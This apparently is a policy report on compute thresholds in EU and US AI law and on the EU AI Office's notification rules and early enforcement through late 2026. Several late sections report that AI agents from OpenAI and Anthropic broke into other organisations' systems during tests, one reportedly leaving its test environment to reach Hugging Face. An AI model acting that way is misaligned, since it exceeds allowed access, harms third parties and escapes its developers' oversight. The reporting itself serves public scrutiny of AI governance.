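Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total compute, and developers could then expand it only by increasing the whole budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction without a compute estimate. The state laws count reinforcement learning, so its growth should eventually bring such models back over the threshold. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from outside, however, because chips achieve a lower and more variable share of their peak speed during this stage.

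None of the five laws counts the computation needed to run a finished model. A reasoning model often does better when it computes for longer on each question, so what it can do depends partly on how much its users are willing to pay, even though its training total stays the same.

Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model picks up abilities that originally took far more compute to produce. Epoch asked whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large one. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds little. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used almost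 50 times as much to train that model, so including the large model's training would raise a small model's total far more. The state laws don't mention synthetic data.

Developers can also distil a competitor's model. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Competitors can save on experiments as well. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Most of the rest went on work such as trial runs and generating data, some of which a company can skip if it learns from others which ideas work. The evidence that followers do so is thin, because MiniMax's higher share fits the theory but Z.ai's does not, and all three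 figures are uncertain.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Many companies adapt models that other companies trained, so the law needs a rule for when an adapted version counts as a new model with a new responsible company. In the EU, the main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding on companies but set out the interpretation the Commission will enforce. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company that made the change then becomes a provider itself. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

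A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use fixed limits instead: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these figures as if they were the ordinary limits, but according to Freshfields they apply only when the original compute is unknown.

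The difference is large for the biggest models. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Using that estimate, a company could spend about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP modifying the model before becoming a provider. Without an estimate, the company would reach its limit at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 46 times lower. Companies therefore have a reason to look for a credible estimate when a developer doesn't disclose its compute.

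The Commission expects few current modifications to reach either one-third limit, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That may change if companies keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. A company that passes the limit with an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data, but one that passes it with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties of that tier, including notification.

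The California, New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent of the one-third rule, and neither did Executive Order 14110 or BIS's proposed rule. The state laws also do not make clear whether a company that modifies another's model must count the compute from the original training run. If it must, a small change to a model above 10^26 could make the company a frontier developer. Otherwise, a company could modify such a model extensively and stay outside the law, as long as the compute it used itself remained below 10^26.

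### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the thresholds governments had designed were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain at a given size. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, so a fixed threshold can exclude a dangerous model and include a harmless one. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the technology does and that regulators combine with other measures of risk.

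Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but considered it the best first filter because it rises with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They argued that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that regulators should use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. They too wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

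The two sides mostly disagree about how often a compute filter will miss something important. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the regulator may never hear about it, and the later tests that Heim and Koessler rely on won't happen.

Epoch's later work supports Heim and Koessler on one point and Hooker on another. Epoch infers compute from test scores, which works only if compute and capability are closely related. Among models of similar efficiency, its estimates are within a factor of about two on average, which favours Heim and Koessler. But if new training methods can replace nine-tenths of the pre-training, a fixed compute threshold soon corresponds to a different level of capability, as Hooker warned. Neither finding is direct evidence of danger, since most of the tests measure general ability.

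On this evidence, the American threshold looks worse than the European one as a first filter, because 10^26 would have missed most of the leading models since GPT-4. Epoch found in September 2025 that most of the state-of-the-art models released after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25, well under 10^26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was above the EU threshold and below the American one. More compute also did not guarantee a better model. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

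### Revising the numbers

Falling chip prices will bring more companies over a fixed threshold, and Epoch concluded that regulators would have to handle a rapidly growing number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower thresholds, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A regulator that raised its threshold to keep the number of models manageable could miss small but capable ones.

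The choice matters most in the EU. If the Commission had adopted the American threshold in mid-2025, 31 of the 33 models on Epoch's list would have lost the presumption of systemic risk, leaving only one model each from xAI and Anthropic. The Commission could have designated some of the others individually, but it would have had to justify each decision.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. No known delegated act has changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

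The Commission has been more flexible about its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. That figure appears only in the guidelines, and the Commission revised it after a public consultation in spring 2025. It had found that its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider these models typical of those the Act should cover. It called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach at present, and said it would keep looking for other criteria, possibly including test scores. The Commission was discussing the lower threshold, but the same doubts apply to 10^25.

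California's Department of Technology will begin annual reviews of SB 53's definitions in 2027. It can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them. New York and Illinois have also written the 10^26 threshold into their laws. If California alone changed its threshold, a developer could be covered for the same model in some states but not others.

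## Notifications of systemic-risk models to the European Commission

The European Commission has explained in detail when a company must notify it of a systemic-risk model, but its public guidance doesn't give the number of notifications it has received, the companies that sent them or the models they covered. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it was not known to have done so by early October 2026. Outsiders have to rely on the rules, a few official remarks, and the names of the companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

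### When the two weeks begin

Article 51 of the Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above 10^25 FLOP meets this condition. *Article 52*, as it stood in the European Commission's online copy in July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

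Because developers plan their compute in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start a large pre-training run. Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace. It knows the total when training starts, so it must notify the Commission by day 14 at the latest, when less than a sixth of the training is done. The model would cross the threshold on day 45, and a deadline counted from the crossing would fall on day 59.

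The start of the two-week notification period is harder to determine when later training takes a model over the threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so a developer that spent 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training could cross the threshold with a little over 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The two weeks would begin when the developer knew that this extra training would take the model over the threshold, and an outsider would struggle to prove when that was.

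The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, usually a calculation of training compute. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method, and its guidelines offer one based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware. Providers can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data is publicly accessible, and they don't have to count the training of the model that generated it. For EU purposes, this answers the question Epoch AI raised about distillation.

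Article 52 requires much less than the American order did. A notification has to show only that the model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, and a separate article covers risk assessments. Still, if companies notify the Commission as required, the AI Office can count the models above 10^25 FLOP far more accurately than Epoch can.

Providers must submit these documents through a platform called EU SEND, which the European Commission says protects their confidentiality and authenticity. The public therefore can't see a notification unless the Commission or the company discloses it.

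### Contesting the presumption

When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, despite its training compute. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

The most obvious argument for leaving the systemic-risk tier is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, an example the European Commission itself gives. Pointing to safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons, will generally not work, because in the Commission's view they reduce a risk without changing the fact that the model presents it.

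The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider contests the presumption, and they end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. The Commission may consider evidence it receives after the notification. Otherwise, the right to contest would be of little use to a company that notifies two weeks into training, before it has a finished model to test.

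These arguments should become easier to make as more models cross the fixed threshold while staying well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same, the AI Office may have to decide many of these cases one model at a time.

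The Commission's guidance describes how to contest the presumption but doesn't mention any provider that has done so. This is weak evidence that none has, because the guidance is general and a provider would send its arguments through the same confidential platform as its notification.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever the model's training compute. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The criteria are listed in an annex to the Act and, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy, and its access to tools.

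The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is the Act's main way to cover models that become capable through better training methods or distillation without using much compute. The Commission has to justify putting such a model in the systemic-risk tier, whereas a model above the threshold stays in the tier unless its provider shows that it should leave.

The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without being notified. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the Commission can apparently do this even if it has not evaluated the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

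There is no known Commission announcement that it has designated any model.

### Models on the market before August 2025

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act for that model. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. A product released in 2026 may therefore have until August 2027 to comply if it was developed from the same run as a model placed on the market before the 2025 date.

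The Commission chose this interpretation for legal certainty. Developers change their models constantly after release, and the Commission could not find a good boundary between a minor update and a new model. But it acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

Public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI should have notified the Commission about GPT-5, which it released five days after the duties began. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the same pre-training run as one of its earlier products in the EU, it has until August 2027 to comply. If OpenAI carried out a new pre-training run and used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, it should have notified the Commission already.

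The transition probably covers most of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, since nearly all came out before the cut-off. If their providers had also placed them on the EU market by then, a missing notification is not yet a breach. Notification was clearly required only for models from new pre-training runs that reached the EU market after the cut-off, and outsiders have no good count of these.

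In guidance from the first year, the European Commission promised to treat companies that had not yet carried out all the Code's commitments as acting in good faith. It was less patient about notifications for models in training, calling notification "straightforward" and expecting providers to send theirs "without any further delay". Some companies may have been late, or the wording may only be emphasis.

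### What the Commission has disclosed

The European Commission's short web page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, written before those powers began in August 2026, comes closest to an official statement that notifications have arrived. The Commission explained there that providers must notify it and must assess and reduce systemic risks, and that the AI Office had "therefore received information" and held technical discussions with providers since the previous year. This information probably included notifications, but the Commission didn't say so.

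Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was similarly vague about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners from April 2026. He said that the Commission was in contact with Anthropic and had "received certain information", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. He also said that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice. None of these reported remarks confirms that Anthropic notified the Commission of the model under Article 52.

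It is also uncertain whether Anthropic has to notify the Commission of Mythos Preview, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. CMS discussed whether a model would fall under the Act if its developer blocked access from the EU but someone used it to hack computers there. Regnier seemed to take a broad view, saying that the obligation to assess and reduce risks covers a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Under the Commission's more specific written guidance, a company that uses a model only internally has still placed it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service it supplies to others in the EU, or if the use affects the rights of people there.

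The AI Office evidently had some working list of systemic-risk providers by late August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

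Ten is the closest thing to an official count of the companies in the strictest tier, but it doesn't show how many of them sent notifications, because the AI Office could have chosen the recipients from notifications, the signatories of the Code, or press reports about large models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission did not publish the recipients' names, although Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests of some kind.

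A published list of models would answer many of these questions. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first edition.

Confidentiality could justify leaving some models off the list. A company that notifies the Commission two weeks into training may not have announced the model, and an entry would alert its competitors. Confidentiality is a poor reason to leave out a model already on sale, because listing it would usually reveal only that its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The transition may be a better explanation, since few models may have completed the procedure so far. The Commission could also be waiting to decide on contested models, but it has given no known explanation.

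By contrast, the Commission quickly published the names of companies that had signed the voluntary Code. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, recorded the list on 11 August 2025, nine days after the duties began.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code to give companies a recognised way to comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security only for systemic-risk models. A company can comply by other means, but it must convince the Commission that they are adequate.

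*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. X, the social media company that merged with xAI in 2025, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign. The table compares these positions with Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

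| Public position | Developers | Models on Epoch's list |
|---|---|---|
| Commission has confirmed a notification | None known | None known |
| Signed the safety chapter | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 23 |
| Signed the safety chapter | Amazon, Microsoft | 0 |
| Did not sign the Code | Meta | 2 |
| Not among the signatories Soares names | Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia, Z.ai | 8 |

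The signatories of the safety chapter account for more than two-thirds of the models on the list, and they have presumably notified the Commission of those that required it. A company that has promised to evaluate its most advanced models and report serious incidents involving them would gain little by hiding their existence. Hiding them would also be risky, because the AI Office could easily ask why a provider with a published safety framework had never sent a notification.

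But a company that signed the Code has not necessarily notified the European Commission of any model. The Commission describes the Code as a way to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which cover documentation, copyright and the management of systemic risks. The duty to notify is in Article 52. A company could therefore sign the Code, carry out its safety commitments and still miss the two-week deadline for notification.

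A signature doesn't show that a company has a systemic-risk model, because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign, and so may a company that only expects to become one. Amazon and Microsoft signed without having a model on Epoch's list, although the list may be incomplete. The signatures also don't show how many models each company should have notified the Commission about, because companies sign for the whole business.

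Companies can announce their own notifications, for example in the documents they publish with a new model. Such an announcement would be much better evidence than a signature. The Commission's general statements do not show whether any company has made one.

### Meta, Chinese developers and others outside the Code

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify the Commission of its systemic-risk models. Meta's position is unclear mainly because of the transition period. If Meta placed Llama 3.1 405B on the EU market when it released the model in July 2024, it has until August 2027 to comply for that model and any later version built on the same pre-training run. A newer Meta model intended for the EU market and trained in a new run above 10^25 FLOP would be different, because Meta would have to notify the Commission as soon as it knew the model would cross the threshold.

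Publishing a model's weights wouldn't exempt Meta from the systemic-risk duties either. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but not if they are in the systemic-risk tier, and a free release can count as placing a model on the market. By August 2027, Meta might reasonably argue that Llama 3.1 405B is too far behind the best models to belong in the tier, but the duties would apply until the Commission accepted that argument.

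ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are the Chinese developers on Epoch's list. If they place models on the EU market, they must appoint an authorised representative there. Some of their models may be available only in China, in which case the Act wouldn't require a notification. The requests Virkkunen mentioned show that the Commission considers some Chinese companies to be within its jurisdiction. But she didn't name the companies in the reported remarks, and the requests may have been about copyright instead of safety.

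CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, doubts that the rules can do much about models whose weights anyone can download. It points to the enforcement action against DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as evidence that a representative in the EU has little effect once copies of a model are circulating. This is a good objection to relying on the Act to control how people use open models, but a weaker one to notification, because the AI Office can learn how much compute a model took without controlling every copy. CEPS also wants the AI Office to be able to test models for dangerous cyber capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

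Aramco, Inflection and Nvidia are also on Epoch's list, but Soares doesn't name them as signatories. She lists only the main signatories, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused to sign. Even a confirmed refusal wouldn't show whether they had notified the Commission.

### Comparing the notifications with outside counts

The number of notifications is undisclosed and may not be zero, so Epoch's list of 33 models doesn't show that companies broke the law 33 times. The number due by now for those models is also likely to be well below 33. The transition probably covers most of them, some may never have reached the EU market, some of Epoch's estimates may be too high, and the Commission would count several releases from one pre-training run as a single model.

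The number of companies is easier to compare. Epoch's list had 12 developers, and Virkkunen spoke of about ten companies. This suggests that the AI Office has identified a group of roughly the right size, though not necessarily the same companies. If the AI Office wrote to the seven safety-chapter signatories in the table and to Meta, only about two other developers received the safety questions.

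Some companies may also have failed to notify. Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a provider for this, and a company outside the Code had made no public commitment that would draw attention to a missing notification. Public evidence doesn't show whether a company ignored the duty, complied confidentially, or has models still in the transition. The comparison with Epoch's list will be fairer after 2 August 2027, when the transition ends and providers must comply for their older models too. If the Commission has published its own list by then, outsiders can compare the two model by model.

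## What the EU AI Office learned and did

By early December 2026 the AI Office had received safety documents, incident reports and answers to a first round of formal questions from the developers of the most advanced models. It has published almost none of this material. It is not known to have evaluated a model under its new powers, ordered a company to reduce a risk, or fined anyone.

### What companies send to the AI Office

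Apart from notifications, the AI Office gets most of its information from companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, because they have promised to send certain documents without being asked.

One document the AI Office receives from each signatory is its safety framework, which covers all the company's systemic-risk models. The company must submit the unredacted text within five business days of adopting it. The framework divides each severe risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and explains which safeguards each tier requires. For example, a company might set one tier for a model that gives useful help to a trained biologist and a higher one for a model that gives the same help to a novice. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

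The company then writes a report on each model, describing the model, giving its test results, and explaining why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version on time.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. They must send updates until they have resolved the incident, and then a final report.

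A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, still has a legal duty to assess its risks and report serious incidents. But it has not promised to send a framework or model reports in the form the Code requires, so the AI Office may have to ask for the same information. Outsiders see much less in either case. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

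### The year without enforcement powers

Until August 2026 the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and providers discussed how the providers assess and reduce systemic risks. On its web page about the enforcement powers, the European Commission describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance and answering providers' questions, and says they were meant to improve providers' practices. The page doesn't name the companies involved or give an example of a practice that changed.

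The AI Office also held meetings with the Code's signatories. One meeting, in March 2026, covered the risk-tier forecasts that each company must include in its framework. Because companies define their own tiers, their forecasts may be hard to compare. A common method would help the AI Office see when the industry as a whole was approaching a dangerous capability. It is not publicly known whether the companies agreed on a method.

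An AI Office official complained that month that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official said the larger providers were holding back the mandatory summary of training data, for example. The complaint is unusually good evidence about the dialogues, because the AI Office preferred to work through them and had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

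The lawyer Mätzler remembers the AI Office's approach in this period as very cooperative. His account is compatible with the official's complaint, because the office had no way to punish a refusal and could therefore get little from the largest companies even if it was patient with every company.

The AI Office learned of some important events before it had its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official added that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

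### The powers that began in August 2026

The Commission has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate since 2 August 2026. The table lists its powers and what it is known to have done with them.

| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | First requests on 24 August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Obtain access to a model and evaluate it | None; Commission preparing its own test environments |
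| Require a provider to reduce a risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The powers form a rough sequence. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and then require corrective measures. To evaluate a model that may be able to attack computers, it needs somewhere safe to run it. In September the German trade site etailment, citing the technology publication Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments so it would not have to rely on developers' own results. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but did not say which models it meant to test.

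AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview companies' staff during investigations. Mondaq describes this power more narrowly, as applying to certain AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot) but not to the models inside them. The difference could matter if an agent escaped from a company's internal tests before becoming part of any product.

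The AI Office is small for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. According to Soares, the Commission had proposed another 38 posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP reported that the expansion was already under way. If the strictest tier contains about ten companies, as the Commission's remarks suggest, the existing safety team has fewer than four people for each.

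### The first formal requests

The best date for the AI Office's first use of its powers is Monday 24 August 2026, when Mätzler says the Commission sent AI developers requests for details of their safety practices. His firm represents companies of the kind that received the requests, and his date fits an interview with Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which she said the Commission had sent them that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, three days after the interview appeared.

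The AI Office's safety questions covered how developers protect their models against theft, through both cybersecurity and the physical security of their buildings and machines. Virkkunen said the aim was to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The AI Office also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

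Virkkunen told Euractiv that the other questions, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only about ten companies received the safety questions, though some news reports have given the figure of 30 for the requests as a whole. The Swiss financial site cash, for instance, mentions more than 30 companies and then adds that the requests also concern safety risks.

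OpenAI and Anthropic are the only recipients Virkkunen is known to have named. Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it had been in close contact for months, so a company that received no safety questions may have already satisfied the AI Office.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information". Accounts differ on whether it could fine a company for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, a company would risk a fine only if it also ignored a second request from the Commission. Mondaq warns of fines for ignoring any request about a general-purpose model. Every company had replied by November, so this has not yet been tested.

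### The replies and the November questions

Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, as reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She did not say whether the answers were satisfactory.

The AI Office had meanwhile sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. She said the Commission still lacked a complete picture because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and because the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas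 volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

This seems to conflict with what the officials stressed in July, that both companies had informed them before the public knew. Both statements could be true if the companies reported the best-known incidents promptly but reported or discovered others late. Virkkunen also said that other companies had had incidents, so some of the press reports may have been about those companies.

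Some reports in October were premature in suggesting that an investigation into the incidents was under way, since in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), for example, described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents. The October reports were probably about the August requests, because the subjects Virkkunen listed at a summit in Dublin the week of the Euronews report (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as in August, and in Lisbon she mentioned only the August requests and the more specific questions of 6 November.

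An investigation may also face a legal objection. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents in question were being tested. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If a court rejected this interpretation, the Commission could still act on released models but would find it harder to penalise companies for what went wrong in their laboratories.

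On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's incidents, possibly that month. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of the story by way of Reuters, attributes the report to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission is not known to have opened the proceedings, which would begin an inquiry but not establish a breach.

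### What the questions suggest about the reports

The AI Office doesn't publish the documents it receives, so its questions are among the best clues to the quality of those documents. A signatory's framework and model reports should already have covered much of what the AI Office asked about safety in August. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and still received formal requests.

There are several possible explanations. The companies' reports may have been too vague, or the AI Office may have sent signatories and non-signatories the same questions to compare their answers. It may also have wanted answers it could rely on in a later case, since companies can be fined for giving false or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The first explanation fits the March complaint about large providers, but the public evidence doesn't rule out the others.

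The November questions are more revealing, because a supervisor with complete incident reports would not need to ask how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen's admission that the picture was incomplete is also more credible than most official statements about the Act, because it reflects badly on a reporting system she is responsible for. Her admission suggests that the AI Office learned of individual incidents through the reporting duty but did not get a reliable count.

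Her admission says little about what the AI Office learned from the frameworks and model reports, or whether it persuaded companies to improve them.

### Training-data summaries as a visible comparison

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it, and anyone can count these summaries. The duty therefore starts at about the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, not at 10^25.

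The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries as the enforcement powers took effect. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. The lab left out models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. If each summary covered one model, providers would have published about two-thirds of the summaries due. The true share is uncertain because some summaries cover a family of models and the lab may have missed some summaries.

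The researchers had to search for the summaries by hand. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's on separate pages almost by accident. They then graded 38 of the summaries against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

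The grades involve judgement, but some of the omissions are easy to verify. The Commission's template has a field for the websites a provider collected data from, but the researchers found no provider that had named specific sites. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The archive changes over time, so a copyright holder can't tell whether a particular page was in the training data. Some providers also didn't identify the programs they use to collect web pages, information that website owners need to block those programs.

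Other cases depend on how one counts models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it built Sol on Luna. Google published one document for a broad family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones, which often revealed real differences between models of the same family. The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from others such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

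The AI Office appears to have found more problems than the lab did. The lab had listed 20 missing models, and less than three weeks after it published its findings, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI Office also wrote to companies that hadn't answered its informal questions, and it may have known of smaller providers that the lab had not examined. The researchers were sharing their results with the AI Office, but there is no evidence that those results prompted the letters.

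Companies may neglect their confidential safety duties at a higher or lower rate. A detailed summary of training data can help a copyright holder sue, so companies have a particular reason to keep it vague. A notification or model report carries less of that risk because only officials see it. But outsiders can notice a missing summary and complain, while only the AI Office would notice a missing model report. The comparison does show that a legal duty alone was not enough to make these companies disclose what the law required.

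### Dialogue or early penalties

The AI Office wants to start with dialogue and use its powers only if dialogue fails. Before August, the European Commission said that the technical dialogues would continue and might intensify. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This approach has practical advantages for a new supervisor, because the methods for testing dangerous capabilities are still developing and engineers may explain a weakness more openly if they don't expect a fine for admitting it.

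The Commission has defended similar caution under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, arguing that its decisions need careful proof to survive in court and that it aims to improve services, not to impose penalties on principle. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, an article in a German regional newspaper, reports that since April 2023 the Commission has opened more than a dozen cases under that law and provisionally found 20 breaches, but has fined only three companies. It has also closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner Meta made concessions. Compared with that record, four months without a fine under the AI Act is not unusual.

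SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, thinks the Commission should not wait. Before August, it joined other groups and researchers in writing to the Commission, asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She thought it could begin with cyber risks but should not neglect biological weapons or loss of control just because no visible accident had yet occurred.

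Penalizing an AI developer carries a political risk for the Commission because most of the leading developers are American. When it fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. If the Commission holds back, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it lacks proof, prefers dialogue or fears a trade dispute.

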